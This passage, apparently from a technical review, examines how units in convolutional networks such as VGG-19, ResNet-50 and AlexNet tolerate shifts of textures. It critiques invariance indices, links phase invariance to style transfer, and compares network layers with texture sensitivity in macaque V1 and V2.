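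The two results are compatible, because a unit can keep responding when its input shifts but change which inputs it prefers. One unit in AlexNet's second convolutional layer kept 87% of its maximum overall response when the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, but its responses to individual shapes there had almost no correlation with its responses at the centre. The shift-invariance index measures the response to one texture across positions, so it would not detect such a change. The two results also cover different ranges of layers. The scatter plots stop at the eighth of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers, while Pospisil and colleagues found their highest scores at the end of AlexNet.

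*Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes two further studies of how invariance changes with depth, with different results. One found that invariance to translation and rotation increased with depth in autoencoders and deep belief networks. The other applied rotations, rescaling and flips to convolutional networks and found that invariance peaked in the middle layers. A claim that invariance rises or falls with depth therefore means little unless it specifies the measure and the transformation.

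The shape units also contradict an earlier claim about VGG-19. *Every Filter Extracts A Specific Texture In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) based the claim in its title on images reconstructed from whole channels of the network, but such an image can look like a texture even when the channel's units detect shapes.

### Averages of template pairs

Shape units tolerate a different kind of change, and Cadena and colleagues devised a second index for it. They took a unit's six templates, averaged every pair pixel by pixel, and rescaled each average to the norm of the templates. Six templates form 6×5/2 = 15 pairs. The linear-combination index is

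linear-combination index = mean response to the 15 averages / mean response to the templates

It seems odd that an average of two good images should be another good image, since the network is nonlinear. The energy model shows how this can happen. If two striped patches have phases p and q, their average is

½ [cos(kx + p) + cos(kx + q)] = cos((p − q)/2) cos(kx + (p + q)/2)

The average of the two striped patches is also a striped patch with the same spacing. Its phase is halfway between theirs, and its contrast is lower. Rescaling restores the contrast, and an energy model responds equally at every phase, so it responds to the rescaled average as strongly as to the originals.

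The toy corner detector uses two energy models to extend phase invariance to a shape. Its templates differ in the phases of their horizontal and vertical edges. Cadena and colleagues found that linear combinations of these templates produced an average activation of 1.00, the same as the templates themselves.

An example shows why the corner survives averaging. If the horizontal edge differs in phase by 60° between two templates and the vertical edge by 90°, averaging the templates reduces the horizontal edge's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) from 1 to 0.75 and the vertical edge's from 1 to 0.5. Rescaling the total back to 2 raises these energies to 1.2 and 0.8. A unit that multiplies the two energies would then respond with 0.96 instead of 1.

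Cadena and colleagues write that any linear combination of the corner templates is highly activating. That claim is slightly too strong. If the vertical edge has opposite phases in the two templates, it cancels out in their average, leaving only the horizontal edge, and rescaling the average cannot restore the corner.

Averaging damages many textures more. If two templates of the grid unit have lines 12 pixels apart, and one grid sits 6 pixels to the right of and 6 pixels below the other, their average has lines 6 pixels apart. Rescaling restores the contrast but not the spacing, and this unit is sensitive to spacing. If the grids also differ in angle, the average is a tangle of crossing lines. Cadena and colleagues found that averaging spoiled the clear patterns in the templates of texture units and substantially reduced the units' responses. For shape units with local tolerance, the averages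 looked much like the templates and the index stayed high.

### Two indices that move in opposite directions

In the scatter plots, units with a high shift-invariance index tend to have a low linear-combination index. Cadena and colleagues report this anticorrelation across a wide range of layers, most clearly in block 3, but give no correlation coefficients.

The definitions of the two indices don't imply this result. The researchers note that a complex cell should score high on both. It responds to stripes at every offset, and the average of two of its templates is usually the same stripes at another offset.

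Pairs of opposite phases are an exception, because they cancel when averaged. Six evenly spaced phases form fifteen pairs, of which six are 60° apart, six are 120° apart and three are 180° apart. The averages keep 87% of the original contrast for the 60° pairs and 50% for the 120° pairs, and rescaling restores it fully. The averages of the 180° pairs are blank. If those three pairs count as zero, even a perfect energy model has a linear-combination index of only 12/15 = 0.8.

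In practice, the templates would not be exact opposites, and rescaling would magnify whatever remained after averaging. If two phases were 178° apart, the average would keep 1.7% of the contrast, and rescaling would multiply it by about 57. The result could be clean stripes or mostly noise, depending on how else the two templates differed. Measuring the norm of each average and the response to it before rescaling would show how often this happens.

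The shared denominator is unlikely to explain the anticorrelation. Both indices divide by the mean response to the templates, so an error in that mean would move both in the same direction and produce a positive correlation.

The choice of templates is a more serious concern, because a unit with more kinds of tolerance has templates that differ more, and an average of two very different images resembles neither. The grid unit's averages may therefore fail only because its templates are so far apart. Comparing units on pairs of templates that are equally far apart would separate this effect from a real difference between textures and shapes.

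A unit can have a high linear-combination index without being invariant. For a single linear filter, the response to the average of two images is the average of the two responses, and rescaling the average image to the original norm cannot lower it. An idealised simple cell therefore scores at least 1, although it tolerates no change of phase. The corner of the scatter plot with low shift invariance and a high linear-combination index could contain both shape units with local tolerance and units that respond to only one pattern. The distance between a unit's templates would distinguish them. Cadena and colleagues measured this distance but did not plot it against the two indices.

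### What a mean hides

The shift-invariance index cannot distinguish a unit that responds moderately to every crop from one that responds strongly to some crops and not at all to others. The table shows this for four model units and a repeating set of stripes. By assumption, each of the first three units responds as strongly to its best crop as to the templates. The fourth responds to every crop at 64% of the template level.

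| Model unit | Shift-invariance index | Lowest response | Standard deviation divided by mean | F1/F0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rectified filter | 0.32 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| Two rectified filters, half a period apart | 0.64 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Four rectified filters, a quarter period apart | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Constant response | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth units have the same index, but one unit's response drops to zero twice per cycle, while the other's does not depend on phase. Reporting the standard deviation across crops, or the response to the 5% of crops that activate the unit least, would distinguish them. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a measure of this kind, based on how much an activation varies when its input is transformed. One study described in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* instead set an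 activity threshold for each unit from its responses to random inputs and checked whether the unit stayed above it. The equivalent here would be the share of crops that keep the unit above its threshold.

F1/F0, the ratio that physiologists use, is less suitable. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2022), in *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity*, applied it to units in a network model of V1. All first-layer units had ratios above 1, as simple cells do. When the network pooled over neighbouring positions, the second layer had about as many complex units as simple ones. But F1/F0 measures only the part of the response that repeats once per cycle. The pair of opposite filters in the table responds twice per cycle, so its ratio is 0, the same as that of a perfectly phase-invariant unit. The ratio also requires a pattern with a definite period, which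 gravel doesn't have.

A map of the responses would preserve more information than any single number. For a conv3_1 unit, the 625 crops form a 25×25 grid of offsets. A unit that tolerates horizontal shifts but not vertical ones would show horizontal bands. A unit that responds only to certain alignments with the pooling squares would show a fine repeating pattern.

### Where the scale begins and ends

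The lowest realistic score is well above 0, because a unit would score 0 only if it responded to none of the crops, and the search maximises those responses. A single rectified filter scores 0.32 in the table, and the four-pixel stripe detector reached 0.4 on its small canvas. A unit with an index of 0.3 or 0.4 may therefore have no phase invariance.

This floor also depends on the window, the contrast of the crops and the size of the canvas. The easiest way to find it is to put model simple cells through the same procedure. A copy of the network with random weights would be a second baseline. Cadena and colleagues tested such a copy in the template search but don't report its shift-invariance index. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of a middling score comes from training.

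A unit could also score 1 because it is unselective and responds to any image with enough contrast, including every crop and every template. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which some untrained networks give nearly the same output for every image and so appear perfectly invariant to translation. To account for this, it compares the similarity between shifted copies of one object with the similarity between different objects. For VGG-19, a researcher could show each conv3_1 unit the crops made for the other 255 units. A texture unit should respond much more strongly to its own crops. The grid unit's templates suggest that it is selective, since they all contain a grid of about the same scale, but the index does not measure selectivity.

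The index can slightly exceed 1 because the templates' mean response can be as low as 90% of the maximum. If all the crops reached the maximum, the index would then be 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

Dividing by the templates' response also makes scores less comparable between units. If two units' crops both average 90% of the maximum response, the unit whose templates also average 90% gets an index of 1, while the unit whose templates average 98% gets 0.92. Dividing by the response to the best image found without the diversity term would give both units 0.9. Cadena and colleagues already had that response for every unit, because they used it to choose the templates.

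### When the search for a canvas fails

A failed search also produces a low score. The researchers averaged three runs at each setting when they plotted activation against template diversity, but they don't mention repeated runs for the canvas. Running the search from several starting points and keeping the best canvas would reduce false negatives, and the spread between runs would show how reliable a single run is.

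Shifting the templates would be a useful check on low canvas scores. If a low-scoring unit keeps responding when one of its templates moves by 2 or 4 pixels, the search probably failed. If the response drops sharply, the low score is probably right. This check works only for small shifts, because a template is no larger than the receptive field and moving it leaves an empty strip along one side. A researcher could fill the strip by extending the template into a larger texture with the method of Gatys and colleagues. That texture could also be a new starting point for the canvas.

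Some shape units may also score low because neighbouring shapes suppress them. Pospisil and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer that preferred circular objects near the centre of its receptive field. Circular boundaries that entered from the surround suppressed it. On a canvas crowded with circles, the neighbouring circles would reduce such a unit's response even when the offset put one circle in the preferred position. Showing the unit one circle at a time would measure its sensitivity to position without this interference.

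### Can synthetic images mislead?

Both the crops and the templates are synthetic, and several studies have found that networks treat synthetic images differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in InceptionV1. They synthesised images for units in its last layer, each of which detects one class of object, and compared every layer's responses to these images with its responses to photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Synthetic images scored close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network.

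Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which images give a unit's highest and lowest responses, and how large those responses are, reveals little about how the unit responds to other images. Unless the network is restricted further, there is always another network with the same extremes but a very different response to some other image. The best general prediction for another image's response is the midpoint between the two extremes.

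The proof is a strong objection to inferring a unit's function from one optimised image. It applies less to the shift-invariance index, which is based on responses that the researchers measured directly, 625 of them for a conv3_1 unit. If all of these are high, the unit tolerates shifts of that texture. It is still uncertain whether the unit also tolerates shifts of textures in photographs.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about VGG-19. Its images came from last-layer units, whose signals pass through the whole network, while a conv3_1 unit has four convolutional layers below it. Hidden units have no class labels, but a researcher could run a similar check by collecting the photographic patches that activate a texture unit most strongly. The activity these patches produce in conv2_2 could then be compared with the activity the synthetic crops produce there.

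Even convincing synthetic images can produce weaker responses. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared photographs with matching images from a diffusion model and found that hidden units responded less to the generated ones. If this effect reduces the response to crops and templates equally, it cancels out in the ratio, so the index is safer than a direct comparison between crops and photographs would be.

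Researchers dispute whether synthetic images drive hidden units more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images drove units in ResNet-50 much more strongly. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) introduces a rival method that matches the statistics of network activity on real images instead of maximising a response. Its supplement compares synthetic images for 90 intermediate units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that drive each unit most. Images from two standard methods drove a unit more strongly than a photograph did in only about 31% and 26% of comparisons. The two findings may not conflict, because the 50 best photographs from a huge collection are hard to beat, and the settings of a search affect how strongly its images drive a unit.

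The templates used in the texture test may therefore give a poor estimate of a unit's maximum response. If a photograph activated a unit twice as strongly as its templates, an index of 1 would mean only that the texture reaches half of the strongest known response. Measuring each unit on a large set of ImageNet patches would show whether photographs activate it more strongly than its templates do.

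The search method can also influence what the images look like. According to Görgün and colleagues, activation maximisation tends to produce repetitive patterns even for units that detect whole objects, which is another reason not to judge a unit by how its canvas looks. They also warn that when a generative model guides the search, it becomes unclear which features come from the network under study and which from the model. Constraints chosen by hand have a similar problem, according to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). But *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that without such constraints, the search tends to end far from natural images. Repeating the texture test with several weights for PixelCNN++ would show whether the ranking of units depends on this prior.

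Synthetic images carry useful information about how units respond to photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports an experiment in which people saw images that strongly activate a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They chose correctly well above chance after seeing synthetic images, and more often still after seeing photographs.

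Photographs could also test phase invariance directly. For the grid unit, a researcher could find pictures of fences, tiles or woven cloth that activate it strongly, then move the 24-pixel crop across each picture one pixel at a time. If the unit also detects texture in natural images, its response should stay high while the crop remains on the pattern. Cadena and colleagues do not report such a test.

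## The weaker phase invariance of ResNet-50

Cadena and colleagues also ran their analysis on ResNet-50 to see whether texture units develop in other networks trained on ImageNet, and found hardly any such units.

They tested the outputs of the first four residual blocks, conv2_1 to conv3_1. The last of these has a receptive field of 43 or 51 pixels, depending on which of its convolutions has the stride of two, so the range of receptive field sizes is similar to the one they tested in VGG-19.

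ResNet-50's templates were on average less diverse than VGG-19's at the same 90% activation threshold. The two networks differed more clearly in their texture crops, as "basically no" ResNet-50 units had crops that looked like their templates. ResNet-50's shift-invariance indices were also closer to zero overall. But averages of template pairs still looked like the templates and strongly activated the units.

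Cadena and colleagues take the strong responses to averages as a sign that ResNet-50's units tolerate local changes. But if the templates are less diverse than VGG-19's, averaging them would also weaken the responses less.

The difference in diversity is itself uncertain. The researchers measured the distance between templates using the activations of the network being tested, so the distance depends on how large those activations are. They don't say how they put the two networks on a common scale. The shift-invariance index avoids this problem because it compares a unit's responses only with each other.

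The test also examines one channel at a time. Four channels that respond to the same stripes at different phases would all score low, but the next layer could add their responses and get a nearly constant total. ResNet-50 may therefore contain phase-invariant information that no single channel carries.

### One trained network of each kind

The two networks differ in much more than residual connections. ResNet-50 has a wider first filter, many 1×1 convolutions, and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. Its units are 4 pixels apart after one convolution and one pooling layer, while VGG-19 reaches that spacing only after four convolutions. Any of these differences, or differences in training, could affect phase invariance. The result comes from one trained network of each kind, so it may not hold for residual networks in general.

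Residual connections are still a plausible cause. Suppose that a block's own layers give a response of 1 to a texture at every offset, while the input that bypasses them is a rectified cosine with a peak of 1. The residual connection adds the two, so the sum varies between 1 and 2, and its average is 66% of its peak instead of the 100% it would be without the connection.

But a residual connection can also add tolerance, as it appears to do for size in ResNet18. The same kind of sum could combine two phases of a texture. Longon's searches give weak evidence that this is uncommon in ResNet18's early blocks. He usually shifted the image at random, but he reduced or omitted the shifts in earlier blocks because large ones made it harder to drive the central unit strongly. A texture unit should tolerate such shifts once its texture fills the image.

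The result is more surprising because ResNet-50's first pooling layer should make most Gabor-like filters nearly phase-invariant, according to Leterme and colleagues' analysis of this kind of pooling. Cadena and colleagues report no results for this layer. Testing it would show whether some of its channels are phase-invariant and the later blocks lose that property.

### A possible link to style transfer

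Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of another image, such as a painting. Gatys and colleagues do this by adjusting the pixels of a new image until it matches the photograph's activations in one layer of a network and the painting's Gram matrices in several layers.

This works much better with VGG networks than with residual networks. Cadena and colleagues suggest that VGG-19's greater phase invariance could be the reason, but they don't test this or propose a mechanism. It is not obvious why phase invariance would help, since Gram matrices already discard position by summing over it.

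One possibility is that the product of two channels' responses is closer to what people mean by style when both channels are phase-invariant. The product at a given position then depends only on whether both patterns are present, whereas with phase-sensitive channels it depends on how the patterns line up.

### Removing residual connections and putting them back

In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) propose a different explanation. They compared VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with both trained and random weights. The trained ResNet-50 produced noisier images than the trained VGG-19 and transferred mostly simple colour patterns. With random weights, VGG-19 still transferred style, but ResNet-50 did not.

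They then changed the architecture step by step, using random weights throughout:

1. They removed every residual connection from ResNet-50. The results improved drastically and came much closer to those of the random VGG-19.
2. They made the network more like VGG, with a 3×3 first filter, simpler blocks and max pooling between stages. This brought a smaller improvement.
3. They put residual connections into this VGG-like network. It then produced the worst images of all.

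These experiments also weaken the older explanation in *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016), which attributes VGG's advantage to its small first filters, since AlexNet and GoogLeNet lose fine detail by starting with large filters and strides. Removing the residual connections improved ResNet-50 even though it kept its 7×7 first filter. Wang and colleagues also added the 7×7 filter, batch normalisation and 1×1 convolutions to VGG, separately or in some combinations, and all of these changes had much smaller effects than residual connections did.

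The researchers judged these images by eye. Because all the modified networks had random weights, the experiments don't show how much residual connections contribute to the problem in a trained network.

### Peaks in the activations

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a few very large activations. In their random networks with residual connections, the largest activation grew with depth, and the entropy of the activations fell. Entropy is high when many activations have similar values and low when a few are much larger than the rest. In the networks without residual connections, entropy was much higher and stayed fairly constant.

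A residual block computes ReLU(F(x) + x), where the input x is never negative because it has already passed through a ReLU. A large value in x stays large unless F(x) is strongly negative in the same channel. Wang and colleagues suggest that the block may be unable to produce such a negative value without also producing large positive values elsewhere, which create new peaks. They followed ten activations through the network and saw this pattern.

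Peaks matter because the style loss squares the differences between Gram matrices. Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 at some position and another has 1. Their squares contribute 100 and 1 to the Gram matrix. A 10% error in the larger entry adds 10² = 100 to the loss, but omitting the smaller pattern adds only 1. The search therefore reproduces a few dominant patterns well and the rest poorly.

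Moving the residual connection within the block could reduce the peaks, but one such change lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 62%. Wang and colleagues instead left the network unchanged and applied a softmax to each layer's activations before calculating the losses:

σ(Fᵢₖ) = exp(Fᵢₖ) / Σₘₙ exp(Fₘₙ)

They showed people pairs of images and asked which one more closely resembled the style image. Thirty people judged each pair.

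| Comparison | Preferred the softmax version, trained weights | Preferred the softmax version, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with softmax or without | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| Inception-v3 with softmax or without | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| VGG-19 with softmax or without | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50 with softmax or VGG-19 without | 66.7% | 76.7% |

For VGG-19, the confidence intervals include 50%, so the softmax may make no difference there. For ResNet-50, it makes a large one.

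It is less certain that the softmax works by smoothing the activations. It makes small activations more even, reducing the ratio between 0.5 and 0.05 from 10 to about 1.6. But it exaggerates differences between large ones, raising the ratio between 10 and 1 from 10 to about 8,100. The rise in entropy that Wang and colleagues report is also weak evidence of smoothing. Their entropy formula applies a second softmax to values that the first has already put between 0 and 1. In a layer with many activations, the formula then gives nearly the maximum entropy even if one activation dominates.

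They mention that multiplying activations by a small constant also worked. If they used the constant on its own, the relative sizes of the peaks stayed the same. A constant of 0.1 makes the style loss 10,000 times smaller but the content loss only 100 times smaller, so part of the benefit could come from a different balance between the two losses. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the softmax also improved texture synthesis, which has no content loss.

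Inception-v3 is also a difficulty for the theory, because it has parallel branches but no residual additions, yet with random weights its style loss was nearly as large as ResNet-50's. Residual connections may be the main cause in ResNet-50, but architectures without them can also fail.

### Weighing the two explanations

The random-weight results count against phase invariance as the main cause. VGG-19 transfers style even with random weights, although Cadena and colleagues found that its units are much less phase invariant before training. Style transfer therefore does not require learned texture units. Their absence also cannot explain why ResNet-50 fails with random weights, because VGG-19 with random weights lacks them too.

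Wang and colleagues also measured the style loss of 100 stylised images per network, using a trained VGG as the judge.

| Weights | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39,000 | 1,800,000 | 34,000 |
| Trained | 25,000 | 38,000 | 23,000 |

ResNet-50's loss is about 46 times VGG-19's with random weights but only 1.5 times with trained ones. Training produces texture units mainly in VGG-19, so it should widen the gap if learned phase invariance were the gap's main cause. These figures are rough, since many of the standard deviations exceed the averages. The researchers also acknowledge that the measure favours VGG.

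The softmax results are stronger evidence because the softmax is applied only in the loss, which leaves ResNet-50's units exactly as sensitive to phase as before. Even so, two-thirds of the choices favoured the trained ResNet-50 with the softmax over the standard VGG-19. Phase invariance could still account for some of the smaller gap between the trained networks, but a network can evidently transfer style well without much of it.

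Experiments with adversarial training suggest another cause. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, replaced a normal ResNet-50's weights with those of one trained to resist adversarial images. The results looked much better, almost as good as VGG-19's, although the network kept all its residual connections. In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues measured how much a small change to an image can alter a layer's output, relative to the typical difference between two images. By this measure, the early layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

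Wang and colleagues object that VGG also works with random weights, so its advantage must come from its architecture rather than its training. This is a good argument against learned robustness being the only cause. But Nakano's result shows that residual connections don't always prevent good style transfer, even without a softmax.

Nakano also describes how Mordvintsev and colleagues got style transfer to work in other architectures by changing how the search represents the image and by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling it. He suggests that these transformations suppress features that make no sense to people. Random shifts could also compensate for a lack of phase invariance, because they force the image to match the style at many offsets. Testing the shifts alone would show how much they contribute.

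### An experiment to separate the causes

The best test would compare networks that differ only in their residual connections. He and colleagues' 18-layer networks suit this because the plain and residual versions have almost the same ImageNet error. A researcher could train several copies of each from different random starting weights, then measure their shift-invariance indices, activation peaks and style transfer quality. Longon proposes a similar comparison for tolerance to size.

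If the plain networks consistently have more texture units, residual connections reduce phase invariance. The connections could also worsen style transfer independently, so this result would not show that phase invariance improves it. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to change phase invariance without changing the connections, for example by rewarding it during training. If style transfer improved while the activation peaks stayed the same, that would directly support Cadena and colleagues' suggestion.

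An easier test would use the adversarially trained ResNet-50. If its units are no more phase-invariant than those of the standard version, phase invariance cannot explain why its style transfer is so much better.

### Later networks

No known study has repeated the texture test on a newer convolutional network or a vision transformer. The closest results come from other measures and other kinds of network.

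In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) identified the position-tolerant edge detectors in InceptionV1, which has no residual connections. They classified these units by inspecting images and weights, and did not report an index of phase invariance.

In the V1 model of Boutin and colleagues, phase invariance depended on how the network pooled. When it pooled over both neighbouring positions and neighbouring features arranged in a circle, the distribution of F1/F0 ratios in the second layer had a sharp peak at 0. This small model of the visual cortex is very different from an ImageNet classifier, but it shows that changing only the pooling can alter phase invariance.

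Vision transformers divide an image into square patches and pass information between all of them. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* shows that the images that best drive units in the first two layers of one such network, ViT-B/16, contain periodic dots, lines and stripes. These patterns look like textures but don't show whether a unit would keep responding if they shifted. Tausani and colleagues searched for invariances in a vision transformer, but they studied units that detect whole objects and did not measure phase invariance.

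The texture test would need some changes for a vision transformer. After the first self-attention layer, a unit's receptive field is the whole image, so for a standard input of 224×224 pixels, a 448×448 canvas would contain 225×225 = 50,625 crops. A researcher could start with just 256 shifts, which would cover every alignment of a texture with the grid of 16×16-pixel patches that ViT-B/16 uses.

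## Shifting a texture and scrambling its phases are different tests

Researchers have also tested networks and visual cortex with phase-scrambled textures. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of each frequency but destroys edges, lines and other structure, whereas a shift moves a texture with its structure intact. Despite its name, phase scrambling does not test phase invariance, because a unit can respond equally to every shift of its texture and still respond much less to a scrambled version.

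### Two meanings of phase

The phase of a texture is its offset relative to the receptive field. An image also has Fourier phases, one for each of the waves that add up to it. Moving the image by a distance d changes the phase of a wave with frequency f by 360° × f × d, so fine waves change phase more than coarse ones. Scrambling instead gives every wave its own random phase.

A pattern made of two waves shows the difference:

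cos(kx + φ₁) + cos(2kx + φ₂)

Suppose the coarse wave has a period of 12 pixels and the fine wave a period of 6. Moving the pattern one pixel to the left adds 30° to φ₁ and 60° to φ₂, so φ₂ − 2φ₁ stays the same. Any other shift also leaves it unchanged, but scrambling the phases usually changes it.

| Pattern | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₂ − 2φ₁ | Brightest point | Darkest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0° | 0° | 0° | 2 | −1.13 |
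| Moved one pixel | 30° | 60° | 0° | 2 | −1.13 |
| Scrambled | 30° | 150° | 90° | 1.76 | −1.76 |
| Scrambled again | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1.13 | −2 |

The original and the shifted copy both have narrow bright lines. A phase difference of 90° produces equally strong bright and dark bands, and one of 180° produces narrow dark lines.

An energy model tuned to a narrow band around the coarse wave gives the same output for all four patterns, whether shifted or scrambled, because it responds only to the coarse wave, whose strength never changes. A unit that takes the highest brightness over one 12-pixel period gives 2 for the original and the shifted copy, but 1.76 and 1.13 for the scrambled patterns. No shift changes this unit's output, but scrambling can.

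Signal processing has a general version of this result. *A novel set of rotationally and translationally invariant features for images* explains that the power spectrum, which records the strength of each frequency, is the same for every shift but loses the relations between phases. The bispectrum keeps these relations by multiplying Fourier coefficients in combinations that cancel the effect of a shift. In the two-wave pattern, one such product has the angle 2φ₁ − φ₂. According to *Selective Disk Bispectrum* (2025), under mild conditions the bispectrum retains enough information to reconstruct a signal except for its position. A representation can therefore stay the same under every shift and still be sensitive to almost all of a signal's structure.

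Scrambling does not always destroy a pattern. If an image consists of one vertical and one horizontal set of smooth stripes, changing the phase of either set only shifts it, so scrambling just moves the image. A grid of thin lines contains additional frequencies, so scrambling changes the profile of the lines but keeps their spacing. The grid unit in VGG-19 might therefore respond fairly well to a scrambled grid.

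### Textures and matching noise

Experiments on visual cortex mostly use irregular natural textures, which contain many frequencies. Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Selectivity and tolerance for visual texture in macaque V2*, describe how they made theirs with a method developed by Portilla and Simoncelli:

1. Pass a photograph of a texture through a set of model simple and complex cells, tuned to different positions, orientations and spatial frequencies.
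2. Record statistics of the outputs, including correlations between pairs of model cells.
3. Start from white noise and adjust its pixels until the new image has the same statistics.

Each photograph defines a texture family. Different starting noise gives different samples of that family, which look alike but have their features in different places. Researchers make a control image by scrambling the Fourier phases of a sample. The resulting noise has the same power at each frequency and orientation but lacks higher-order structure, such as continuous contours.

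The texture modulation index compares a cell's responses to the two kinds of image:

M = (r_texture − r_noise) / (r_texture + r_noise)

An index of 0 means that the texture and the noise produce equal responses, and an index of 0.12 means that the response to the texture is 27% stronger. In macaque recordings, the index averaged about 0 in V1 and 0.12 in V2, the next visual area, which gets most of its input from V1.

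The energy model predicts an M near 0 because the average squared output of a linear filter over a whole image depends only on the image's power spectrum, which scrambling preserves. Filters that are rectified but not squared can even respond more strongly to noise than to texture. Natural textures tend to produce many weak filter outputs and a few strong ones, which lowers the average size of the output for a given mean square. If the outputs follow a Laplace distribution for the texture and a Gaussian for the noise, M is −0.06.

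### Network layers that resemble V1 and V2

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz applied this test to AlexNet in a preprint, *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018), and an article, *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (2020). They used 225 textures (15 samples from each of 15 families) and 225 noise images from the macaque experiments. They halved AlexNet's first stride, which gave units receptive fields of 15 pixels in the first layer and 39 in the second, a ratio closer to that between receptive fields in V1 and V2.

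The average index was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. Only 11% of first-layer units had a positive index, compared with 94% in the second layer. The two layers therefore differed in the same direction as V1 and V2, but more strongly. The second layer's average fell to 0.05 when only that layer had random weights, and to 0.01 when both layers did. Training produced most of the effect, as it did for the tolerance that Cadena and colleagues measured in VGG-19.

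AlexNet and V2 differed in how strongly they preferred each texture. Laskar and colleagues therefore looked for a set of 103 units, as many as the recorded V2 neurons, whose average index in each texture family was closest to the neurons' average. They chose the units one at a time and tested the set on images they had not used to choose it. The error in the table is the Euclidean distance between the units' 15 family averages and the neurons'.

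| Layer of AlexNet | Average index of the layer | Error of the selected units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2, with random weights in layers 1 and 2 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

An error of 0.22 over 15 families corresponds to a typical miss of 0.06 per family, about half of V2's average index. When the researchers left out a family and predicted it from the others, the error rose to 0.32, so part of the match was specific to the families they used for the selection.

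Layer 3 responds more strongly to noise than to textures on average, yet it contains 103 units that match V2 better than the selected units of layer 2 do. A low error therefore shows only that a layer contains a V2-like group, which may not be typical of the layer. Averages taken without selecting units are better evidence for the claim that texture sensitivity first appears in layer 2.

In VGG-16, a shallower relative of VGG-19, the errors after the five pooling layers were 0.63, 0.42, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.21. The largest drop is between the second and third pooling layers, where receptive fields grow from 16 to 44 pixels. VGG-19's conv3_1, which contains the grid unit, is in the same part of the network. Texture sensitivity is therefore plausible there, but the errors come from a selected population and do not show which units prefer textures to noise.

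### Rectification, pooling and normalisation

To find out which computations mattered, Laskar and colleagues measured the error after each step of AlexNet's second layer. It was high after convolution, then fell to 0.33 after rectification and 0.22 after pooling. Local normalisation, which divides a unit's response by a term based on the activity of units at the same position, left the error at 0.22. Laskar and colleagues attribute the main improvement to pooling in the preprint and to rectification in the article, although the measurements are nearly the same in both.

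Some of the improvement from rectification may come from how the index M is calculated. Before rectification, responses can be negative, so the sum in the denominator of M can be close to zero, which makes the index erratic. Pooling could help because taking the maximum over neighbouring positions favours images that produce a few strong responses over those that produce many moderate ones, and textures tend to produce a few strong responses.

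When the researchers retrained AlexNet without normalisation, the error rose from 0.22 to 0.30. That increase is not much smaller than the change that pooling made, although they describe the effect of normalisation as only mild.

The preprint also tested two networks with built-in tolerance to shifts. HMAX takes maxima over neighbouring positions, and ScatNet takes the modulus of complex filter responses and averages it. The average modulation indices in their second layers were low or negative. This suggests that discarding position through pooling does not by itself produce a preference for natural texture, but the comparison is not controlled because the models differ from AlexNet in many ways.

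### Later models and recordings

Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing receptive field selectivity in area V2*, had already proposed a way to combine tolerance with selectivity. The subunits of their model V2 cell measure how model V1 responses change across positions, orientations and frequencies. The cell rectifies the subunits' outputs and sums them, much as a complex cell pools over simple cells. The model accounts qualitatively for V2's stronger responses to naturalistic images. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* reports that, in a test with 97 texture families, even a weighted sum of V1 inputs can produce this preference.

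Other researchers trained models without object labels. In *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021), a model that represents each image with few active units reached an index of 0.112, close to the 0.13 measured in human V2 with brain imaging. This is weak evidence, because the figure comes from the setting that matched V2 best out of several tried. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) reports a model that matches the texture modulation of the 103 recorded V2 neurons better than the models it was compared with.

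*Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model* (2020) used scrambling during training instead. A model trained on natural textures classified 67.4% of test images correctly, and one trained on phase-scrambled textures classified 51.5% correctly. Power at each frequency is therefore enough to recognise some textures, and a unit can be selective for a texture without using its higher-order structure.

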